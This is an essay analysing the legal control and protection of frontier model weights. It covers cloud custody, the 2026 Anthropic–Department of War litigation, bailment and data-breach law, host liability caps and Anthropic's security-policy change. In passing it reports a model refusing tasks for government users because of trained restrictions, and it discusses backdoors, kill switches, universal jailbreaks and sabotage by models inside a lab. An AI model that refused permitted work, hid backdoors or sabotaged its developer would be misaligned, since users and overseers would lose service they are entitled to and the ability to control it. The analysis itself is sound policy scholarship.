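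These assurances mainly concern customers' data, and a developer cannot log in to check whether they also cover its weights. Bedrock has to decrypt the weights to answer a prompt, so Amazon's systems must be able to obtain a readable copy even if no Amazon employee can. If an intruder got into the deployment account, the developer would have to rely on Amazon to report the intrusion and respond to it.

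### Who controls Claude on a government network

In 2026 two American courts considered what a developer can still do to a model after delivering it to the government. The US Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, had been using Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge one designation in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington.

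The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which Judge Rita Lin quoted in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors.

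Anthropic answered with a declaration from its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who said the company's part in a deployment ends when it supplies the model to the department or a prime contractor. After that, it can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the department's prompts. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't patch it as a software company patches a program. It has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the department test before approving it for use. Claude Gov's monitoring gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitoring can't intervene. The two disputed restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

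S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter a deployed model. The lawyer also conceded that the department had no evidence of a way to update Claude without the department's consent, although an audit was under way. By July the government had changed its argument. According to Parloff's (2026) live account of the next hearing, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government said that a buyer can take a rifle apart to inspect it but can't do the same with a frontier model. It argued that Anthropic had "privileged access" to its models, and that each new version gave the company another chance to build in a restriction without telling anyone. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the memo had been about control after deployment, and that the department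 changed its theory after learning that Anthropic had no such control.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She wrote that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access" to deployed models. On the newer argument, she observed that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. That didn't make a supplier an "adversary", as the statute required, and the department could have dropped Claude using its ordinary purchasing powers. Much of her decision concerned retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism rather than engineering. The evidence about access came from Anthropic's own executive, and Lin accepted it because the government offered nothing to contradict it. It is weaker proof than an independent inspection of the network would be, but it is specific, and the government had the machines and strong reason to rebut it.

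The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute before it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use, and does not mention an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and wrote that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. One known example, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, as Lin had noted.

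Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also didn't think the statute required a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute was aimed at subversion through deception, not at a supplier openly enforcing its terms.

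The two courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. Anthropic had no control over the copy on the government's network, but it decided what the next copy would be like. The department had considerable control over its own copy, as it showed by removing Claude from its systems, which it told Lin it would finish doing by 30 September. But it had no way to get a better model without its supplier. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) points out that the department needs contractors to grant it intellectual property rights if it wants to modify and upgrade AI systems, with or without their help. Even with those rights, it would need people who could do the training.

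The two decisions may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

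Anthropic has far more power over its commercial service. In June 2026 the White House ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company suspended both models for everyone (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Customers who had only model access lost it at once. A customer with the weights on its own closed network could have kept running them, though doing so might have broken the law or its contract.

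### Keys, premises and weights in use

In most of these arrangements, control and access depend more on keys and logins than on premises. An engineer working from home can read the weights, but the building's landlord can't. Anthropic trained and owns Claude Gov but can't switch it off on the department's network because it has no login there. If only the developer holds the key, moving an encrypted file to another host changes who has custody of it but not who can read it.

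That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because many companies store their encryption keys in a key management service run by the same cloud company that stores their files. Cloud companies build these services so that their staff can't extract a key, but the developer still has to trust the host's design to keep the host from getting the keys. The developer can avoid this by keeping the keys on its own equipment, but then it has to run that equipment reliably.

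Encryption keys protect weights much less once the model is running. Suppose a developer keeps its key in its own office and releases it each morning to a rented server, which decrypts the weights and loads them into memory. A host administrator who can inspect that memory can then copy the weights without the key. If the developer cancels the key at noon, the server can't decrypt the file again, but the copy already in memory keeps working until someone clears it.

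Confidential computing moves much of this power from the administrator to the chipmaker and whoever approves the software. Physical access to the premises also becomes important again, because the accelerator's memory stays unencrypted. Reading the weights from that memory would take skill and equipment that an ordinary technician doesn't have, but a state that recruited the technician could supply both.

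A developer that says it "holds the keys" may therefore be describing little more than its control over stored weights. For weights in use, it needs to know who can get a readable copy without anyone else's help. On an ordinary rented server, that group includes the developer and the host's most privileged administrators. On a service like Bedrock, it may include the host's systems but not the developer.

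## Bailment and the care a holder owes the owner

A host that can read a developer's weights may have a duty to guard them even if its contract with the developer doesn't include one. The oldest possible source of this duty is *bailment*, the legal relation that arises when one person (the *bailee*) holds goods belonging to another (the *bailor*) and must take care of them and return them. A cloakroom attendant becomes a bailee by taking a coat, even without promising anything.

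Bailment has four elements. The owner delivers goods to someone else, who accepts them, takes possession of them and must later return them or deal with them as the owner directs. Delivery can come through a third person, and courts can infer acceptance from what the holder does. They are stricter about possession, which many American states require to be exclusive. Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, describes a case under Virginia law over batteries that Lotte had stored in a warehouse. The company that owned the building was not a bailee because it never had exclusive possession of the batteries, and a data centre landlord is in much the same position.

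### Grades of care since *Coggs v Bernard*

In *Coggs v Bernard* (1703), Bernard had agreed to move some casks of brandy from one cellar to another for Coggs. He handled one cask so carelessly that it broke and the brandy ran out. An English court held him liable even though he wasn't a professional carrier and took no payment.

Chief Justice John Holt used the case to sort bailments into six kinds, borrowing heavily from Roman law. He also rejected a rule from 1601 that made bailees pay for stolen goods however carefully they had kept them. Later writers reduced Holt's scheme to three grades of care, based on who benefits from the bailment.

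| Who benefits | Everyday example | Traditional duty | Equivalent with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owner | A neighbour minds a dog for free | Slight care | A partner company stores a backup as a favour |
| Both | A warehouse charges for storage | Ordinary care | A cloud company charges to store and run a model |
| Only the holder | A friend borrows a car | Great care | A laboratory borrows a model for its own research |

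Most hosting benefits both sides, so a host that counted as a bailee would owe ordinary care, which is the care a sensible business would take of its own property of the same kind and value. A host that knows it is storing a frontier model would therefore have to do more than one storing holiday photographs.

The grades of care are hard to apply when the parties haven't agreed a price. A textbook chapter, *21.2 Liability of the Parties to a Bailment*, gives the example of a bank that offers its customers free safe-deposit boxes. Some courts see this as a favour to the customers, and others as a way to keep their business. The same problem arises when a cloud company gives a young developer free computing credits. English courts now mostly avoid it by requiring whatever care was reasonable in the circumstances, including whether the holder was paid.

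### When goods go missing

An owner usually can't find out what happened inside someone else's warehouse, so courts make the bailee explain a loss. The owner must prove only that it delivered the goods and that the bailee failed to return them or returned them damaged. In England the bailee must then prove that it took reasonable care, or that its carelessness didn't cause the loss. In *Houghland v Low* (1962), a coach company had to pay for a passenger's suitcase because it could not explain how the suitcase disappeared from the luggage compartment.

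Many American courts require less of the bailee. In *Claflin v. Meyer*, a New York case from 1878, thieves had broken into a warehouse. Once the warehouse had shown that a burglary occurred, the owner of the goods had to prove that the warehouse's carelessness had made it possible. Ramsey (2026), in *AI, Data Breaches, and an Old Lesson from the Law of Bailment*, compares the case with modern hacking and stresses that the warehouse was not liable merely because the thieves had succeeded.

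A warehouse that cannot explain a loss fares much worse. In *I.C.C. Metals v. Municipal Warehouse* (1980), a New York warehouse lost about $100,000 worth of indium, an industrial metal, and suggested without good evidence that someone had stolen it. The state's highest court presumed that the warehouse had taken the metal for itself and refused to apply a contract term that would have limited damages to a tiny fraction of the metal's value.

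A bailee that gives the goods to the wrong person can't defend itself by showing that it took care, because misdelivery is a form of conversion. If a hacker broke through a host's defences and took the weights, the host could try to show that those defences were reasonable. But if the hacker posed as the developer and persuaded the host's support staff to send the file, the case would look more like misdelivery, and the host's precautions wouldn't help it.

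Bailees often pass goods on to someone else, which lawyers call *sub-bailment*. In *Morris v Martin* (1965), a woman sent her mink stole to a furrier, who passed it to a specialist cleaner with her consent. One of the cleaner's employees stole it. England's Court of Appeal let her sue the cleaner, although she had no contract with it, because a business that knowingly takes in another person's goods for payment owes that person care directly. If a cloud provider keeps a developer's weights in another company's data centre, the developer might likewise have a claim against that company.

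Sub-bailment can also bind the owner to terms it has never read. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Hong Kong, held in *The Pioneer Container* (1994) that an owner who lets a bailee subcontract on any terms must accept the terms the bailee agrees to. The owners in that case therefore had to take their dispute to Taiwan.

A bailee can reduce its duty by contract, but courts read such terms narrowly and statutes restrict them. The cleaner in *Morris v Martin* had excluded liability for goods "belonging to customers", but the court held that the term didn't cover the stole because the cleaner's customer was the furrier, not the stole's owner. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that excludes liability for negligence generally has to show that the exclusion is reasonable. American commercial law lets a warehouse cap the damages it pays, but the cap doesn't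 apply if the warehouse takes the goods for its own use.

Smith (2016), in *Smith on Newman on Bailments*, distinguishes bailment contracts from attempts to rewrite property law for everyone. A bailor and a bailee can change part of what they owe each other, but they can't impose their own law of trespass on strangers. A disclaimer can therefore weaken a developer's claim against its host without affecting the developer's rights against a thief.

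### The argument for treating a host as a bailee

The argument for applying bailment to weights is that a developer pays a host to hold something valuable, which the host knows belongs to the developer. The host also controls the building, the machines and the technicians, so it can prevent some thefts that the developer can't. A warehouse in this position would owe care for a crate of machine parts, so it seems odd for a host to owe nothing for weights worth far more.

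A holder owes a duty of care because owners can't watch over things they have handed to someone else. That reason doesn't depend on the things being physical, and it applies to model weights because a developer can't watch over a file in a host's data centre. The usual objection to applying bailment to weights is that they aren't goods. This is a serious obstacle in England, where *Your Response* confined possession to physical things, and less of one in the United States.

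Even if a file could be the subject of a bailment, the host may not possess it. In American parking cases, a driver who gives an attendant the car keys usually creates a bailment, but one who locks the car and keeps the keys has usually just rented a space. A developer that uploads encrypted weights and keeps the decryption key resembles the second driver, so this added protection may weaken its claim in bailment.

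Safe-deposit boxes suggest a different answer, because many American courts treat the bank as a bailee even though the customer has a key and the bank doesn't know what is in the box. The developer's argument for bailment is stronger on a service like Amazon's Bedrock. The host there copies the weights into accounts that the developer can't enter, so it possesses that copy about as fully as anyone can possess a file.

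The host's knowledge also varies. Cloud companies don't normally inspect their customers' files, and a bailee isn't usually responsible for hidden valuables it had no reason to expect, such as jewellery in the boot of a parked car. A company that rents out thousands of servers and sees only encrypted traffic might not know it holds the weights, but one that sells access to a developer's model by name can hardly claim ignorance.

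Payment doesn't settle whether the host is a bailee either. The developer pays mainly for computing power, much as a tenant pays rent, and a landlord isn't the bailee of a tenant's furniture. The host can vet its technicians and search people as they leave, but the developer decides which of its own employees get passwords, so the host isn't best placed to prevent every theft. If either company's mistake could have caused a leak, it would be unfair to presume that the host was to blame.

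Another objection is that the host returns nothing, because the developer normally tells it to delete its copies when the contract ends. But a bailee may deal with goods as the owner directs instead of returning them, and an instruction to delete is such a direction. Bailees also don't always have to return the identical thing. A grain store, for example, gives a farmer back the same amount and grade of grain, rather than the same grains.

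A different dispute arises when the holder returns the hardware without the data. In one New York state court case, the defendants argued that a bailment claim had to fail because they had produced the plaintiff's backup drives, though without the music that was supposed to be on them. That argument treats the drives as the only thing the owner handed over, but the owner cared mainly about what was on them.

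The hardest objection to a bailment claim is that a thief's copy leaves the original in place. The host can still return a perfect file on request, so by the ordinary test it has met its obligations under the bailment. The developer would have to argue that the file was valuable partly because it was secret, and that copying therefore damaged it. This argument fits the duty to return goods in good condition, but it stretches the idea of damage, because every number in the file is unchanged.

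### Bailment claims over stolen personal data

The closest decisions concern hackers who stole personal information from companies. In *Richardson v. DSW* (2005), an early American case against a shoe retailer, the court accepted that intangible property could be the subject of a bailment but dismissed the claim because the retailer had never agreed to return the customer's information.

Customers made the same kind of claim after hackers broke into Sony's PlayStation Network in 2011. Judge Anthony Battaglia of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed it in *Detert et al v. Sony Computer Entertainment America LLC et al* (2012), partly because the customers had accused Sony of poor security but not of deliberately keeping their information. He was also "hard pressed to conceive" how they could have delivered personal information to Sony as property and expected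 it back. Bailment damages usually reflect the value of property the bailee failed to return, and he thought any damages here would be available through the customers' other claims. The customers cited *Kremen*, the sex.com case, but Battaglia thought a domain name was different from personal information.

The next year a court dismissed a bailment claim against the games company Blizzard. According to Ropes & Gray's *Recent California Decision Demonstrates Challenges Faced by Plaintiffs in Data Breach Litigation* (2013), the court stated that no court had ever held personal information to be a chattel (a movable object) that someone could bail. In 2014 a judge in Minnesota dismissed a bailment claim against the retailer Target by customers whose payment card details had been stolen by hackers. He was willing to assume that intangible property could qualify, but the customers and Target had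 never agreed that Target would return the details. He also read the law of bailment as requiring Target to have wrongfully kept the information, and thieves had taken it instead.

Ommen (2015) criticises these rulings in *Bailment Claims*, arguing that a bailee is liable for failing to take care, so it shouldn't matter that Sony and Target didn't intend to keep anything. *Richardson* itself defined bailment to include goods that the holder deals with as the owner directs, so no promise to return them is needed. Ommen also finds it odd to dismiss a bailment claim as a duplicate of other claims that the court had largely dismissed too. Ommen writes for a firm that represents plaintiffs, but the point about intention is right, since a warehouse that leaves its door open can't defend itself by saying that burglars took the goods.

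Some of the other reasons for these rulings apply less strongly to weights. A developer gives a host a particular file to store and run, while an online shop keeps a customer's card number as a by-product of a sale. The file also has a commercial value that an accountant could estimate, whereas people whose personal details leak often struggle to show a loss.

### The case for extending bailment to the cloud

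D'Onfro (2022), in *The New Bailments*, makes the fullest case that bailment should cover cloud storage. Companies such as Apple and Amazon now store on their servers the photographs and documents that people and businesses used to keep in albums and filing cabinets. If these belongings were physical, bailment would govern the relationship between the owner and the company that stores them. D'Onfro describes bailment as a mandatory relationship, so the parties can't escape it by leaving it out of their contract.

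This would limit what cloud companies can put in their contracts. D'Onfro collected 58 cloud storage contracts and found that most had a general disclaimer of liability for lost data. A bailee can't disclaim its whole duty of care, so courts would have to strike out some of those terms or examine the facts before enforcing them. The study concerns storage, which is simpler than hosting a frontier model. It also concentrates on lost data, while a developer worries more about a leak than about losing a copy. A court might have less sympathy for a large developer that negotiated its own contract than for a family that accepted standard terms.

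Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court took a similar view of stored data in his dissent in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The police had obtained months of a suspect's location records from phone companies without a warrant. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional protection for information they share with a company. Gorsuch wrote that "entrusting your stuff to others is a bailment". A driver who gives a valet the car keys still owns the car, and a valet who takes it for a joyride has broken the terms on which he received it. Gorsuch thought the same might be true of some data that companies hold for their customers. His dissent left much undecided, including which sources of law judges should use to decide what counts as a person's property (Kahn-Fogel, 2020).

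Gorsuch returned to the subject in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) held that police conducted a search when they obtained a suspect's location history from Google. The majority relied on privacy, but also noted that users reasonably regard these records as their own even though Google stores them. Gorsuch agreed with the result but based it on property. He observed that Chatrie could edit, export and delete the records, and that Google had promised to protect them from unauthorised access.

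He also cited a Colorado decision that police had interfered with a man's possessory interest in his search history by copying it. This could help a developer, because police who copy a file leave the original where it was. But the court was deciding what counts as a seizure by the state, and a civil court wouldn't have to treat a private thief's copy the same way.

No other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion. Justice Samuel Alito rejected the bailment argument in a part of his dissent that no one else joined, writing that it "radically reconceptualizes the traditional understanding of property rights". *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, notes that Gorsuch described a bailment in *Chatrie* without using the word. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Chatrie the Shrinking Third Party Doctrine* (2026), court decisions that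 protect the privacy of hosted data also affect the legal exposure of the companies that hold it. Any such effect is indirect, because the constitutional rule limits what the government can take from a host but doesn't require the host to protect the data from theft.

### The same duty through negligence

Gorsuch's *Carpenter* dissent had already influenced a data-breach case. TIC International, which administers employee benefits, lost the names and Social Security numbers of Rodney Krupa and about 187,000 others to hackers in March 2022. Krupa sued for negligence and breach of contract. TIC argued that the theft alone hadn't injured him because he couldn't show that anyone had used his details.

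In *Krupa v. TIC Int'l Corp* (2023), Judge James Sweeney of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana rejected that argument. If this were a bank robbery, he wrote, "no one would blink". He reasoned that people give companies their data on the understanding that the companies will take reasonable care of it. Quoting Gorsuch's dissent, he concluded that this was a bailment. Krupa hadn't pleaded bailment as a separate claim, but Sweeney used it to explain why TIC owed Krupa care and why the exposure of Krupa's number was an injury. Mealey's *Data Breach Suit Against Benefits Firm Survives Under Bailment Theory* (2023) reported that the negligence and contract claims survived on that basis.

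Law Journal Newsletters' *Yes, You Are My Data's Keeper* (2023) said *Krupa* could bring about a major shift if other courts followed it. In June 2024, the court that decided *Krupa*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, declined to follow it in *Johnson v. Nice Pak Products, Inc.*, where hackers had stolen employees' details from a maker of wet wipes. Judge Jane Magnus-Stinson acknowledged *Krupa* but dismissed the bailment claim because the company had never had exclusive possession of the data. The employees could still use their social security numbers and give them to anyone.

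Magnus-Stinson nevertheless let the employees sue for negligence and breach of an implied contract. She reasoned that an employer who left its staff's Social Security numbers in an unlocked box on the pavement would plainly be negligent, and that digital records are no different. The employees could therefore rely on a duty of care without bailment.

Other courts have reached the same combination of results. Bloomberg Law's *Taylor University Must Face Tort Claims Over Security Breach* (2024) reports that an Indiana university escaped a bailment claim but had to face claims for negligence and breach of contract. A California judge did much the same in a case against a relocation company, according to Mealey's *Suit Against Relocation Firm Over Data Breach Mostly Survives Dismissal Motion* (2025). In April 2026 a federal judge in North Carolina also dismissed a bailment claim against a shoe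 retailer, according to Mealey's *Shoe Retailer Data Breach Plaintiffs Sufficiently Allege Standing, Judge Rules* (2026). All these decisions came at an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so none establishes that the defendant was careless.

The reasoning in *Nice Pak* would weaken a developer's bailment claim against a host, because the developer also keeps copies of its weights and can send them to other hosts. The developer could answer that each copy is a separate thing, and that only the host possesses the copy on its servers. A social security number doesn't have separate copies in this sense, since an employer holds the same number that the employee remembers.

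A developer could not easily sue in negligence instead. Many American states apply an economic loss rule, which bars negligence claims for purely financial harm, especially when the person suing could have dealt with the risk in a contract. The judge in the Target litigation dismissed the customers' negligence claims under the laws of five states for this reason. Magnus-Stinson described the rule as one for commercial disputes and declined to apply it to employees' claims against their employer. Some of the employees' harm, such as worry and lost time, wasn't purely financial. A dispute between a developer and a cloud company is plainly commercial, and nearly all the developer's loss would be financial.

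In the case closest to a developer suing its host, the court ruled against the customer. Trinity Health, a hospital group, had paid the software company Blackbaud to store its records, and hackers stole data on more than 3.2 million of Trinity's patients. In August 2022 a federal court in Indiana dismissed the suit because Trinity and its insurer hadn't plausibly shown that their expenses were injuries the law compensates, according to Orrick's *District Court dismisses ransomware suit alleging negligence* (2022). The law firm KJK reports that in May 2023 the same court held that Indiana's common law imposed no duty on Blackbaud to protect data Trinity had entrusted to it. Less than five months earlier, the court in *Krupa* had found such a duty under Indiana law.

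People with no contract can sometimes do better than those who have one. In October 2024 a federal judge in California allowed consumers to sue Accellion, whose file-transfer software had exposed their details (Inside Class Actions, *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed Consumers Duty of Care*, 2024). A court willing to protect consumers may still expect a business customer, such as a developer, to have negotiated its own protection.

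### If a technician copies the weights

Suppose a developer runs its model on a cloud company's servers. A technician sent to repair a server copies the weights onto a portable drive and sells them to a rival. The service never stops, and the cloud company's copy remains intact.

In England the developer would probably have no claim in bailment, because the servers and drives belong to the cloud company and the developer never delivered any physical goods. The developer would be better off if it had supplied its own drives and the cloud company had taken possession of them. If the technician then walked out with a drive, the cloud company would have failed to return the developer's property, and the developer could try to recover the value of the weights as well as the hardware. If the technician copied the drive and put it back, the cloud company could return it undamaged, even though the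 developer's real loss would be the same.

An American developer would have more room to argue, especially in New York, where *Thyroff* allows conversion claims over some electronic records. It could contend that a file that can be converted can also be bailed. It would still have to persuade the court that the cloud company had exclusive possession of the file and that copying a file counts as damaging it. In California, the trade secret statute might displace the claim, as it displaced conversion in *Silvaco*.

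If the court found a bailment, liability could depend on the technician's job. The cleaning firm in *Morris v Martin* was liable because it had entrusted the fur to the employee who stole it. The judges treated theft by an employee whose work had nothing to do with the fur as a different case. Under that rule, the cloud company would be liable for theft by a technician it had assigned to repair the server, however carefully it had vetted them, but not necessarily for theft by a janitor who wandered into the room. American courts have more often excused a bailee whose employee stole for personal gain, provided the bailee took care in hiring and supervising that employee. Under that approach, the developer would have to show a lapse in care, such as letting technicians work alone or carry storage devices into the building.

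The developer would also have to prove its loss. The fall in the weights' value to the developer is a better measure than the cost of training, because the developer still has the model. If it had expected to earn another $500 million from the model before a newer one replaced it, and competition from the stolen copy reduced that to $400 million, it would have lost $100 million regardless of what training cost. It might also claim what it spent on investigating the theft, although Trinity failed to recover similar costs.

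Damages under this measure can be very small. If a foreign military bought the weights and used them in secret, the developer might lose no customers. The theft could be extremely dangerous to other people, but a claim in bailment compensates only the owner of the goods.

The presumption of negligence would help the developer less than it helps the owner of a missing suitcase, because it applies when the bailee can't return the goods or returns them damaged, and here the cloud company can still produce the file. The reason for the presumption still holds, since the cloud company has the door records, camera footage and system logs, and the developer doesn't. If an English court accepted the copying as damage, it would make the company prove that it had taken care. In New York, the company could answer, as the warehouse did in *Claflin*, that a thief had taken the weights, and the developer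 would then have to prove that the company's carelessness had let the thief succeed.

The developer first has to show that the stolen copy came from this cloud company. It may have stored identical files in three companies' clouds and in its own backups, and a rival's copy doesn't show which one the thief used. Ramsey advises companies to document their security decisions before a breach so they can later show they acted reasonably. Those documents would help the cloud company defend itself, but the developer can't count on seeing them before it sues unless its contract gives it the right to inspect them.

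## What developers and cloud hosts promise about security

A developer needs a contract to get the right to inspect its host's records or to hold the host to more than the ordinary care a court might require. Cloud companies publish standard terms that bind them to any customer who signs up. Developers publish safety policies that describe how well they protect their weights, but these policies don't give anyone a contract to sue on.

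### Dividing the work of security

Cloud companies split security between themselves and their customers under the *shared responsibility model*. In Amazon's version, Amazon handles security "of" the cloud, which means guarding the buildings and maintaining the machines, the cables and the software that divides one machine between several customers. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which means managing what it puts there, including its passwords, its encryption keys and the settings that control who can reach its files.

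How developers and cloud hosts divide security work depends on the service. A developer that rents bare-metal machines is responsible for nearly all the software on them, while one that uses a managed storage service mainly chooses the settings.

The failure is the host's if a technician copies a drive, and the developer's if a criminal logs in with an engineer's stolen password, even though the weights leave from the host's machine. Theft of weights in use is harder to attribute, because the host owns the chip and guards the room, but the developer usually decides whether to pay for confidential computing. After a theft from the chip's memory, each could say the other should have prevented it.

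Amazon wrote its shared responsibility model for its customers, and an AI developer isn't always one. On Bedrock, the customers are the businesses that send prompts, and the developer is closer to a supplier. How its weights are protected there depends on a private agreement with Amazon, so the published customer terms are only a rough guide.

### What the standard terms say

In 2025, Amazon's standard customer agreement promised "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content. That sounds much like the ordinary care a bailee owes, but the agreement also disclaimed any warranty that the content would be secure. Amazon also promised not to access or use the content except to provide the service or obey the law. A developer needs a term like that to keep its trade secret rights.

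Amazon goes further for machines built on Nitro, its system for separating server management from customer data. Since 2023, its service terms have stated that its staff have no technical means of reading or copying content on those machines. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design that year and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. A developer could more easily prove a breach of this promise than of one to take reasonable measures. However, the promise concerns the tools Amazon gives its staff, so it doesn't cover attacks on the chips with laboratory equipment.

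Google and Microsoft made similar general promises in their 2025 terms. All three companies excluded liability for indirect losses and lost profits, and capped their remaining liability.

| Host | Security promise | Usual cap on damages | Special rule for data or secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Reasonable and appropriate measures | 12 months' fees for the services behind the claim | Excludes the value of the customer's content |
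| Google | Technical, organisational and physical measures | 12 months' fees under the agreement | No cap if Google infringes the customer's intellectual property |
| Microsoft | Appropriate technical and organisational measures | 12 months' fees for the product | No cap for breach of confidence, except where customer data is involved |

Google's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, so its liability would be uncapped if it copied a customer's weights to improve its own Gemini models. The cap would probably apply if Google carelessly let a thief into the data centre, because carelessness alone doesn't infringe a trade secret. Microsoft's terms also lift the cap for infringing intellectual property. Their exception for breach of confidence helps a developer much less, because it excludes customer data, which includes weights that a customer uploads.

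Courts may refuse to enforce a liability limit that protects deliberate wrongdoing. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), a factory that made a company's barbecue sauce allegedly offered a copy of it to the shop chain that bought the original. The contract between the factory and the company excluded damages for lost profits. California's Supreme Court held that such a clause can't limit damages for wilful injury to the other party. A developer could use this ruling against a host that stole its weights, but not against one that guarded them badly.

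### How far a cap falls short

A cap based on fees doesn't depend on what the weights are worth. Amazon has long charged about 2.3 cents a month to store a gigabyte, so storing a two-terabyte backup costs about $46 a month, or $552 a year. If someone stole the weights from that backup, Amazon could argue that the claim involved only its storage service and that it owed at most $552. A court might read the clause more generously, but the developer would have to persuade it to do so.

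A much larger contract also leaves a gap between the liability cap and the possible loss. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and described the deal in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026. A standard 12-month cap would limit liability to $15 billion, based on a year of payments at the full rate. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* puts Anthropic's valuation in its latest funding round at $965 billion. A theft that wiped out 5 per cent of that value would cause a loss of about $48 billion.

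| What the developer pays | 12-month cap | Assumed loss | Most it could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $46 a month for storage | $552 | $100 million | Less than 0.001% |
| $2 million a month for servers | $24 million | $100 million | 24% |
| $1.25 billion a month for data centres | $15 billion | $48 billion | 31% |

The loss figures are invented, and nothing public shows that SpaceX's contract has a standard cap. Even so, the percentages overstate what the developer could recover. A cap is based on the fees from the previous 12 months, so the developer could claim much less if the theft happened in the second month of a contract. The exclusions also apply before the cap does. When a rival gets a developer's weights, the developer mostly loses future profit or the value of the file itself. If the terms exclude those losses, the developer may be able to claim only the cost of investigating the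 theft and replacing its keys.

Hosts have a reasonable defence of these terms. They charge for computing power, and the price is the same whether the customer's file is worth $1,000 or $10 billion. The developer knows what the file is worth, so it can encrypt or insure the file, or pay for a better-protected service. But a host that will never pay for most of the damage has less reason to spend money preventing it. With the largest customers, the fear of losing their business probably gives a host more reason to invest in security than the contract does, since losing a customer that pays $15 billion a year would cost the host far more than most awards of damages.

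### Contracts the public can't read

Large customers often negotiate changes to the standard contract, including a separate, higher liability cap for data breaches, a right to audit the host and a deadline for reporting an intrusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which should give it leverage to negotiate such terms.

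Frontier developers and their hosts keep their contracts secret, so it is mostly unknown whether developers obtain such terms. The passage from SpaceX's S-1 gives the price, term and notice period, but nothing about security. Some secrecy is defensible because a published list of a data centre's defences would help an attacker, but it is harder to see how publishing the size of a liability cap would do so.

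A developer's bargaining power also depends on how badly it needs computing capacity. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes Anthropic as so short of capacity before the SpaceX deal that it made its subscribers' allowances run down faster at busy hours. A developer that short of capacity may accept weaker security terms to get it sooner. SpaceX had its own reasons to make a deal. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

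### The May 2025 change to Anthropic's policy

Because the contracts are secret, outsiders have looked to developers' safety policies to learn which attackers the developers claim to keep out. The most detailed argument so far concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. That policy contained the ASL-3 Security Standard, a level of protection for models that might, among other things, help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

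Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to resist. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Anthropic (2026) describes this change as a minor revision to a footnote.

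Anthropic explained its reasons in the policy's changelog, reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons scenarios it feared involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than from theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of stealing the model didn't much affect the risk. For models that could automate AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the models inside the company.

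This reasoning is plausible for a lone employee with a grudge. It is weaker for outside criminals because they often get in by taking over an insider's account, and a company that can't stop a well-placed employee may also struggle to stop someone using that employee's login.

### Habryka's argument about the hosts

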